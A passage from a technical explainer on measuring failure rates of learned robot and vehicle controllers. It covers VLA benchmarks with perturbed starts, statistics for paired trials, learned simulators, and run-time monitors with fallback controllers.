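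### Whether the changed tasks were still possible

The filter removed easy tasks but not impossible ones. For example, an arm might start with its gripper pressed against an object, or with a joint so close to its limit that the arm can't reach the bowl in time.

Later results answer most of this question, because one successful run proves that a start is solvable in that simulator. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists 89.7% success under changed arm starts for the model X-VLA, so at most 10.3% of the starts, about 160, can be impossible. On the final set, π0 failed from 94.0% of the starts, so at least 89% of its failures came from solvable starts. If researchers published the outcome for each start, a tester could combine the successes of all models and further reduce the number of starts that might be impossible.

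Fei and colleagues graded the benchmark's tests by running four models on each one, from level 1 (solved by all four) to level 5 (solved by none). These levels don't measure solvability either, because they depend on which models were run. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a newer model that solved 53.3% of the level 5 tests, across all seven kinds of change, but failed almost a fifth of those at level 1.

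### Results from 2026

Newer models cope much better with changed arm starts, but the differences between them are large. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained a model called ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO. It succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard runs and from 942 of the 1,550 changed arm starts. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports a larger drop. The table compares these models with others that have published both scores:

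| Model | Standard LIBERO | Changed arm starts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynin-Robotics | 98.1% | 48.2% | *Dynin-Robotics* |
| ABot-M0, trained for *RoboSeed* | 96.75% | 60.77% | Ma and colleagues |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 99.0% | 75.7% | *MachEmbodied-U0* |
| π0.5, a successor to π0 | 96.9% | 77.5% | *ΔWAM* |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 89.7% | *ΔWAM* |

X-VLA and Dynin-Robotics have the same standard score, but X-VLA's success rate from changed starts is 41.5 percentage points higher. *ThinkWAM* (2026) gives separate counts for the four groups of tasks. Its model's success rate under changed arm starts ranged from 70% on Long to 78% on Spatial, so long tasks alone don't explain the failures.

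Training on altered scenes helps little with kinds of change that are missing from the training data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs, which they made by replaying the movements from LIBERO demonstrations in changed scenes. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new arm poses, which the training data did not include. Replaying demonstrations is a poor way to produce new arm poses, because the same movements from a different pose take the gripper to the wrong place. This weakness is hard to see in the model's overall score of 79.6%.

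Scores for the same named model can also vary between laboratories. ΔWAM lists π0's published score of 6.0% on the final arm starts alongside a rerun that scored 40.8%. The two runs may have differed in training or input preparation. Both scores are far below the model's standard result of more than 90%, but the difference between them is larger than many of the improvements reported in new papers. A tester comparing two controllers should therefore run both instead of copying one score from a publication.

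Moving the objects can lower a controller's score as much as changing the arm's starting pose. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares results on LIBERO-Pro, another altered version of the benchmark. A version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO scored 96.0% with different objects but only 20.8% with the objects in different positions. The paper's own model scored 57.5% with changed positions, but it lost 36.5 points on LIBERO-Plus when the arm started in a new pose.

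### Wrong information about the arm's pose

An arm can also start in its usual pose while the controller receives a wrong measurement of that pose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIBERO-MOR* as one of 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. They used five starts for each of the 40 tasks. Every disturbed run had a matching clean run with the same task and start, so differences in the objects' positions couldn't explain the result.

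Seven VLAs had success rates of 79% to 97% in clean runs and 40% to 63% in runs with disturbances. Errors in the gripper's measured position and angle were among the most harmful disturbances. With typical errors of 1 to 5 cm and 5° to 15°, the models kept on average 39% of their clean success rate.

When Chen and colleagues replaced all of the arm's own measurements with zeros, three of the models kept 7% or less of their success rate on uncorrupted inputs. The other four did about as well as they had with only a tenth of the measurements missing, perhaps because they could see the arm in the images. A tester should change the arm's starting pose and corrupt its measurements in separate runs, because a controller that relies on images might handle corrupted measurements well and still fail from an unfamiliar pose.

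All runs stopped after 220 steps, so some of the recorded failures may have been slow recoveries.

### Task failure and unsafe movement

So far, "failure" has meant that the arm didn't finish its task. For safety tests, the failure set should instead contain events such as hitting a person or crushing an object. An arm that never moves fails every task without harming anyone, while one that knocks over a glass while putting a bowl on a plate may still pass the benchmark. We can't tell from π0's 6.6% how often its arm hit something.

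Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, measured how arms moved in successful runs on LIBERO-Plus. In one run with a new camera viewpoint, the arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and completed the task, so it counted as a success. One of their measures was jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Let p_t be the gripper's position at step t and h the time between steps. The acceleration a_t and the size of the jerk j_t are then approximately

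$$a_t=\frac{p_{t+2}-2p_{t+1}+p_t}{h^2},\qquad j_t=\frac{\lvert a_{t+1}-a_t\rvert}{h}$$

A steady movement has zero jerk, while sudden starts and corrections raise it. Here are the results for the Spatial tasks with changed arm starts:

| Model | Success | Change in mean jerk | Change in gripper opening and closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.9% | +8.1% | +18.9% |
| VLANeXt | 61.6% | +6.8% | +12.0% |
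| OpenVLA-OFT | 21.1% | +28.7% | +79.5% |

Even when OpenVLA-OFT succeeded, its arm moved more abruptly and its gripper opened and closed much more, possibly because it tried to grasp the object repeatedly. Models with similar success rates can also differ in how smoothly they move. With new camera viewpoints, π0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of Spatial runs and VLANeXt in 68.0%, but mean jerk rose by 24.1% for π0.5 and 3.2% for VLANeXt.

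Higham and colleagues excluded failed runs, where the most dangerous movements may occur. Jerk is also an imperfect measure of danger, since an arm can move smoothly into someone's hand. They also describe RoboEval, another benchmark, which records collisions and slipping objects. These are closer to what a safety tester needs. A tester can record contact forces, collisions and emergency stops in every run and report them separately from task success.

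### Restoring the same start on a real robot

In simulation, a program can restore a start exactly. ThinkWAM compares two versions of its controller with the same camera images, instruction, scene and random seed. On a real robot, someone has to put everything back by hand. A practical procedure is:

1. Draw the starts at random before the first trial, and fix the number of trials.
2. Store the arm's joint angles for each start so that the arm can return to them by itself.
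3. Mark where each object belongs and photograph the finished layout from a fixed camera.
4. Before each run, lay the photograph over the live camera picture and adjust the objects until the two match.
5. Run every controller once from that start, in random order, and photograph the layout each time.

The marks that show where to place the objects must not appear in the controller's images, because a strip of tape could change what the controller does. The tester can instead position the objects with a template and lift it off the table before the run. It also helps if the person who places the objects doesn't know which controller comes next, since a small shift could favour one controller.

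Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared four controllers on a real two-armed robot. The tasks were to clean a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. They used the same randomly drawn starts for every controller and ran the controllers in rotation, so a gradual change such as a warming motor would affect all of them. In a fixed rotation, each controller always follows the same one and may be affected by changes that controller made to the objects, such as stretching the bag. Random order also avoids this problem by varying which controller runs before which.

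Which controller looked better depended on the starts. With the sponge and pot in familiar positions, π0 succeeded in 83% of trials and ACT, a smaller controller trained for this one task, in 85%. With random positions, π0 succeeded in 80% and ACT in only 32%. Some of the published rates, including 83% and 85%, can't come from the stated 50 pass-or-fail trials, so the exact counts are uncertain, but ACT's drop is too large to be explained by rounding.

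Zhang and colleagues also saw two of the controllers miss objects by less than 1 cm. If an operator puts the sponge back 1 cm from its mark, that error alone could decide the result. The tester can check how much this matters by restoring one start several times and running the same controller each time. The arm's pose is much easier to restore than a pair of shorts, so real tests could vary the arm's start with little extra work.

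Safety stops and timeouts both counted as failures. That is reasonable for measuring task success, but a safety tester needs to know how many failures were safety stops.

### Using few trials well

Testing four controllers on four tasks in three settings, with 50 trials for each combination, requires 2,400 trials. If each trial takes two minutes, including the reset, that is 80 hours of robot time. Many teams run fewer trials. *CIALLO* (2026) used 20 for each method and task on each of its two real robots.

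Using the same starts for both controllers can make a small test more informative. Suppose controller A succeeds from 40 of 50 starts and controller B from 32. If the two sets of starts are unrelated, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time between equally good controllers. With shared starts, the tester can ignore those where both succeeded or both failed and look only at the rest:

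| Starts where only A succeeded | Starts where only B succeeded | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 7 | 13% |

The totals are 40 and 32 in both rows, but only the first row is strong evidence that A is better. The tester needs to save the outcome of every start to tell which row applies. With very few trials, even shared starts may not give strong evidence. If the controllers differ on only five starts and A wins all five, there is still a 6% chance that two equally good controllers would split at least that unevenly.

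*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new method with a baseline on the same 1,506 simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks. Among the tasks with changed arm starts, the new method alone succeeded on 45 and the baseline alone on 10. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in a million comparisons. With changed camera viewpoints, the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

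### Learned video simulators

Researchers are also training neural networks on robot videos to act as simulators. The network takes the current camera images and the arm's next movement and predicts the next images. The controller being tested uses the predicted images to choose the next movement, and the loop repeats. The tester can start from a photograph of a real table, or edit the photograph to move a cup, without resetting anything by hand.

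ΔWAM describes several recent systems. Ctrl-World predicts images from several cameras and stores earlier poses so that a controller can interact with it in a loop. WALL-SS is designed for long runs. ABot-PhysWorld is meant to prevent physically implausible contact, and WorldSync addresses errors that appear when the arm moves differently from an expert.

These last two problems matter most for testing. If the network has learned mainly from successful runs, it may show the gripper picking up a cup that the real gripper would have missed by 1 cm. The simulated success rate would then be too high, especially from unusual starts. ΔWAM uses a video simulator more cautiously, to find which parts of a scene respond to small changes in an expert's movements, and trains its controller on real recordings.

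ΔWAM's overview gives no figures for how often simulated outcomes match real ones, and realistic images don't show that they do. A tester has to run the same starts on the robot and in the simulator, then compare the two outcomes for each start. Comparing overall success rates isn't enough, because if each succeeds from 60 of 100 starts, the outcomes may match on all 100 or on as few as 20.

Once the tester has these pairs, a few real runs can correct a large number of simulated ones. Let F be 1 for a real failure and 0 for a success, and let G be the simulated result. With n starts tested in both places and N more tested only in simulation, an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate is

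$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}G_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-G_i)$$

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second corrects its average error. Both sets of starts must be random draws from the same distribution.

Suppose the real and simulated failure rates are both 40%, and the tester has 100 paired runs and 10,000 simulated ones. The 100 real runs alone would give a typical error of 4.9 percentage points. The table shows what the simulator adds:

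| Starts on which the two agree | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 3.2 points |
| 76% | 4.9 points |
| 70% | 5.5 points |

The simulator is worth about 130 extra real runs at 90% agreement, but at 70% the tester would do better to ignore it. The agreement also has to hold for the unfamiliar poses from which these controllers fail most often, and a simulator checked only with the arm in its usual pose may be wrong about those.

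## Stating what a test covers and keeping the controller within it

A failure rate is only useful to other people if they know which test produced it. Take the retrained car, which slows at 7.9 m/s², and leave aside its hidden fault. A complete claim about it could read:

> In simulator 5.1, controller 2.0 hit a stationary obstacle in 9 of 3,000 independent runs (0.30%), so its failure rate is below 0.52% with 95% confidence. We drew starts uniformly from speeds of 0 to 30 m/s and gaps of 0 to 100 m, on a dry road. We left out gaps below v²/16, where v is the starting speed, because full braking can't stop the car in that distance. Each run lasted 5 s, and we counted any contact as a failure.

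If the tester gives the ranges but omits "uniformly", the claim reads like a limit for any use of the car within those ranges. An operator whose cars meet obstacles at 20 to 30 m/s would expect a rate below 0.52% and get 0.83%. For starts within 1 m of the viability boundary, the rate is 24%. Both figures are compatible with the test because their start distributions differ from the test's, even though they cover the same region.

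The other parts matter too:

| Part left out | How the claim could mislead |
|---|---|
| Region | A reader may apply it to a wet road, where the car can need twice the gap |
| Excluded starts | With the doomed starts included, 19% of runs end in a collision |
| Time limit | Stopping every run after 2 s would cut the measured rate from about 0.29% to 0.05% |
| Failure definition | Every impact is slower than 3.4 m/s, so a tester who counts only impacts above 5 m/s finds none |
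| Number of runs | Three failures in 1,000 runs also give 0.30%, but the upper limit is then about 0.8% |
| Versions | The earlier controller fails from 7.7% of viable starts |

### When one run leads into the next

Even a complete claim covers only runs that start the way the test runs did. In use, the car may start on a dry road and reach a wet one, which takes it out of the tested region. A robot arm that has just put a bowl on a plate starts its next task from wherever its gripper ended up. Changing only the starting pose cut one model's success rate from 94.2% to 6.6%.

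Suppose a robot arm fails 1% of the time in each of two tasks when a tester runs them separately, but 4% of first-task runs succeed with the arm in a pose that the second test never covered. If the second task fails in half of those runs, the pair fails about 4% of the time, compared with the 2% expected from the separate tests. To measure this, the tester saves the state at the end of each successful first-task run, including the controller's memory, and starts the second task from there. The tester then checks the result by running the whole chain in every order the operator will use.

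A satellite test shows how hard it is to repeat a start within a chain. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) flew a learned controller that turns a small satellite by changing the speed of three spinning wheels. In one experiment it made seven turns, two minutes apart. Before each of the last six, the team reset the satellite's estimate of its orientation to the same value, so that the controller faced the same turn each time. The satellite took between 44 and 96 s to settle, compared with less than 40 s in simulation. The reset changed only the estimate, so the wheels kept whatever speed they had. The wheels also responded unreliably at low speeds, which the simulator didn't model.

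Handovers also create unfamiliar start states. In July 2026, DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced flights of an F-16 controlled by an AI agent (DARPA, 2026). *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control during the tests. The pilot may hand over control in a steep turn that the agent would never have entered.

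In a car, the controller's memory can determine the result. A controller that needs half a second of images to measure distance may not react in time if the driver hands over too close to an obstacle.

A handover test can work as follows:

1. Collect states in which people or other controllers have handed over, or let another controller drive in the simulator and interrupt it at random moments.
2. Restore the commands in effect at that moment, such as a half-pressed brake, as well as the physical state.
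3. Run each start with the learned controller's memory empty and again with it warmed up, and vary the delay before it takes control.
4. Report a separate failure rate for each source of handovers.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, with the learned controller handing over to a person who needs time to react.

The first seconds after activation need particular attention. The satellite's wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to about 20 s after the controller switched them on. In one successful turn, the satellite was already rotating at 6.2° per second about one axis when the controller took over, although the controller's final training runs had all started at 5° per second or less about each axis.

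### Monitors and fallback controllers

No list of start states will include every state that a controller reaches in service. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before deployment will always leave such a gap, and recommends adding protection during operation, which engineers call run-time assurance. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the state is still recoverable, and hands control to a simpler fallback controller before it becomes unrecoverable.

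The standard design is the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (2021) defines the design's recovery region as the states from which the fallback can always regain control while the system stays safe. The monitor switches to the fallback at the edge of this region. The paper's early example is the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

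The recovery region depends on the fallback, so it can be smaller than the viability kernel. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the car is in the kernel if the gap is at least 25 m. A fallback that brakes at only 6 m/s² needs 33 m, so a monitor that waits until the gap is 25 m will switch too late.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two views on how far engineers must verify the fallback. Under the first, they must thoroughly verify the fallback, the monitor and the switch. Under the second, they can leave the fallback unverified if the computer checks the fallback's plan during operation and always keeps the last plan that it found safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such checks can replace verifying the fallback in advance. The fallback can therefore be a neural network,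 but the checks still rely on an accurate model of how the system moves.

Some monitors adjust the learned controller's command instead of replacing it. The filter that Eisele and colleagues train picks the acceptable action closest to the one the controller proposed. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) notes that a filter can enforce several limits at once, while a switch usually handles one or a few and may intervene more often than necessary.

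### Why the switch has to come early

Suppose the braking car's fallback is full braking at 8 m/s², and the brakes reach full force 0.3 s after a measurement. If the monitor switches to the fallback at 20 m/s with exactly 25 m left, the car travels 6 m before it starts to slow, then hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s.

The monitor also has to allow for measurement errors and for what the learned controller might do during the delay. Let v̂ be the measured speed, e_v and e_d the largest errors in speed and gap, τ the delay and a the car's strongest acceleration. The monitor should switch while the measured gap is still at least

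$$e_d+(\hat v+e_v)\,\tau+\tfrac12 a\tau^2+\frac{(\hat v+e_v+a\tau)^2}{16}$$

With errors of up to 0.5 m/s and 1 m, and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the switching gap at 20 m/s grows like this:

| Allowing for | Switching gap |
|---|---|
| Full braking only | 25.0 m |
| Also the 0.3 s delay | 31.0 m |
| Also measurement errors | 33.4 m |
| Also acceleration during the delay | 35.9 m |

If the monitor checks only at intervals, the delay must include the longest time a dangerous state can go unchecked. The wider margin makes the monitor intervene unnecessarily at gaps from which the learned controller would have stopped by itself. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) therefore evaluates an aircraft system on how well it prevents crashes (protection) and how often it intervenes without need (nuisance).

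A tester can check protection by replacing the learned controller with one that accelerates towards the obstacle whenever it has control. If the fallback still prevents every collision, its protection doesn't depend on the learned controller behaving well. The nuisance test should use the real learned controller and ordinary start states.

### A supervisor for a small racing car

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), Evans, Betz and colleagues trained a controller on a real one-tenth-scale racing car while a monitor kept the car from crashing. They computed the track's viability kernel in advance, using a method from *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017). The state was the car's position and heading. Their grid had 40 cells per metre in each direction, 41 headings and nine steering angles.

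Ten times a second, the supervisor takes the learned controller's steering command and predicts where the car will be at the next step. If that state is in the kernel, the supervisor passes the command to the car. Otherwise, a simple program steers the car towards the centreline. The learned controller receives a penalty each time this happens, so it learns to stay within the kernel without having to crash. On the real car, training took two laps and about ten minutes, and the car never crashed.

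They then removed the supervisor. On one simulated track, the controllers completed 95% of laps on average, compared with 70% for controllers that had trained by crashing and restarting. About one lap in 20 still ended in a crash, so a crash-free record with a supervisor is a result for the controller and supervisor together. A test report should give the failure rate with and without the supervisor, and how often the supervisor intervened.

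For every state in the kernel, some steering command keeps the car safe, but the fallback might choose a different one. A tester should run the centreline program from every state in the kernel, or at least from those near its edge, and remove any state from which the car crashes.

The supervisor also needs to know where the car is. At 2 m/s the car moves 20 cm between checks, or eight grid cells. If the position estimate could be wrong by 20 cm, the designers could compute the kernel for a track whose walls are 20 cm further in. That covers position errors but not heading errors, whose effect grows as the car moves. The vehicle model also resets sideways slip to zero before each prediction. This is reasonable at a slow, constant speed, but at racing speeds sliding tyres could carry the car out of a kernel computed this way.

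### Monitors already in service

The satellite that Djebko and colleagues flew in late 2025 has an independent monitor called the Safety Cage. If the satellite turns faster than 20° per second about any axis, the monitor switches off the active controller and sends no further commands. Doing nothing is a safe fallback for this satellite because it collects enough solar power even while it tumbles, but it would not be safe for a car moving at 30 m/s.

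The final controller was trained to stay below 10° per second, which leaves a buffer. Based on the published figures, the wheels can speed up the satellite's fastest axis by about 3.5° per second every second. Going from 10° to 20° per second therefore takes about three seconds, or three cycles of the satellite's control loop.

Fighter aircraft have for years carried monitors that can override the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, it begins the recovery "at the last instant" and has been on the F-35 since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip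 Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a company executive who credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This is evidence that it protects pilots and aircraft, but the figures don't include needless recoveries.

Monitors over learned controllers have a shorter record. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the US Air Force used an experimental jet to test rules that keep an autonomous controller within limits set by the user. The announcement gives no intervention or failure rates. NVIDIA describes the driving software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned system alongside a conventional one that adds safety limits. To judge such a system, a reviewer would need to know when the conventional part takes over and how often it has done so.

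### Faults to look for in a test report

A tester can make almost any controller look safe by narrowing the region after seeing failures. Suppose a controller fails from 5% of starts, in tiny pockets all over the region. In 300 runs, the tester sees 15 failures, excludes a small box around each from the region, and reports no failures in the other 285 runs. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 1.1% on the failure rate, although the true rate in the remaining region is still close to 5%.

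In a report, this fault appears as limits with no physical reason, such as a region that leaves out speeds of 5 to 7 m/s at gaps of 40 to 45 m. The report may also cover a smaller region than the operational design domain (ODD) does, or fewer runs than planned. A plan written and dated before the first run makes such changes visible. If the tester has a good reason to narrow the region, the simplest remedy is to draw new start states from the remaining region. The operator must also be able to keep the controller out of the excluded part.

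Starts reused from training are harder to notice, because the report may describe them as the environment's standard starts. Warning signs are random seeds that also appear in the training files, or a test failure rate almost the same as at the end of training. A reviewer can ask for a few hundred runs with new seeds. If the failure rate rises clearly, the controller had probably adapted to the old starts. If it doesn't, the new starts may still come from the same narrow distribution as in training, so the reviewer should also compare the test and training distributions.

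A simulator can match the real system in ordinary runs and still be wrong near the boundary. If the real car's brakes are 2.5% weaker than the simulated ones, the retrained car needs about 1.5 m more to stop from 30 m/s, which is twice the width of the strip containing all its simulated failures. But from a gap of 80 m it stops in time both in the simulator and in reality, so a thousand matching runs from there wouldn't reveal the error. Signs of this fault are a single average for agreement between the simulator and the real system, or comparisons that all come from easy starts.

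Hobbs and colleagues used a better comparison for another learned satellite controller. They couldn't know the exact start state before the flight, so they repeated the ground tests afterwards from the state the satellite had recorded. The satellite's orientation mostly stayed within 5° of the predictions, but the largest differences came while it was settling after large turns. A tester interested in those moments should report the error during them separately. A tester can make similar comparisons for a car near the boundary by using a soft obstacle.

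The last fault is applying a controller's test results to a retrained version. Signs of this are a test older than the network file, a report with no version number, or a description of the new network as a minor update. Djebko and colleagues' satellite can store several networks and load any of them on command, so the satellite's name doesn't identify the controller. They flew one network, then trained it further because its original training had set no limit on how fast the satellite could turn, so the first network's flight doesn't count as a test of the second.

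Some evidence remains valid after retraining. The viability kernel and the fallback's recovery region stay the same if the brakes, the road and the fallback haven't changed, but the controller's safe set and failure rate need new tests. The tester should rerun every start from which the old version failed, but exclude those runs from the new failure rate, which needs to be estimated from new random starts. A change to the sensors or the monitor can require new tests even if the network is identical.

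Testing every new version of a controller takes a lot of work when updates are frequent. During training, Eisele and colleagues require each new safety filter to pass an evaluation in a learned model before it acts on the system. For spacecraft whose controllers receive regular updates from the ground, Hobbs and colleagues write that concrete steps for verification are not yet established. If a controller eventually learns on board, engineers will have less time to test each version before it acts, and Hobbs and colleagues expect safety to depend heavily on monitors and fallbacks.
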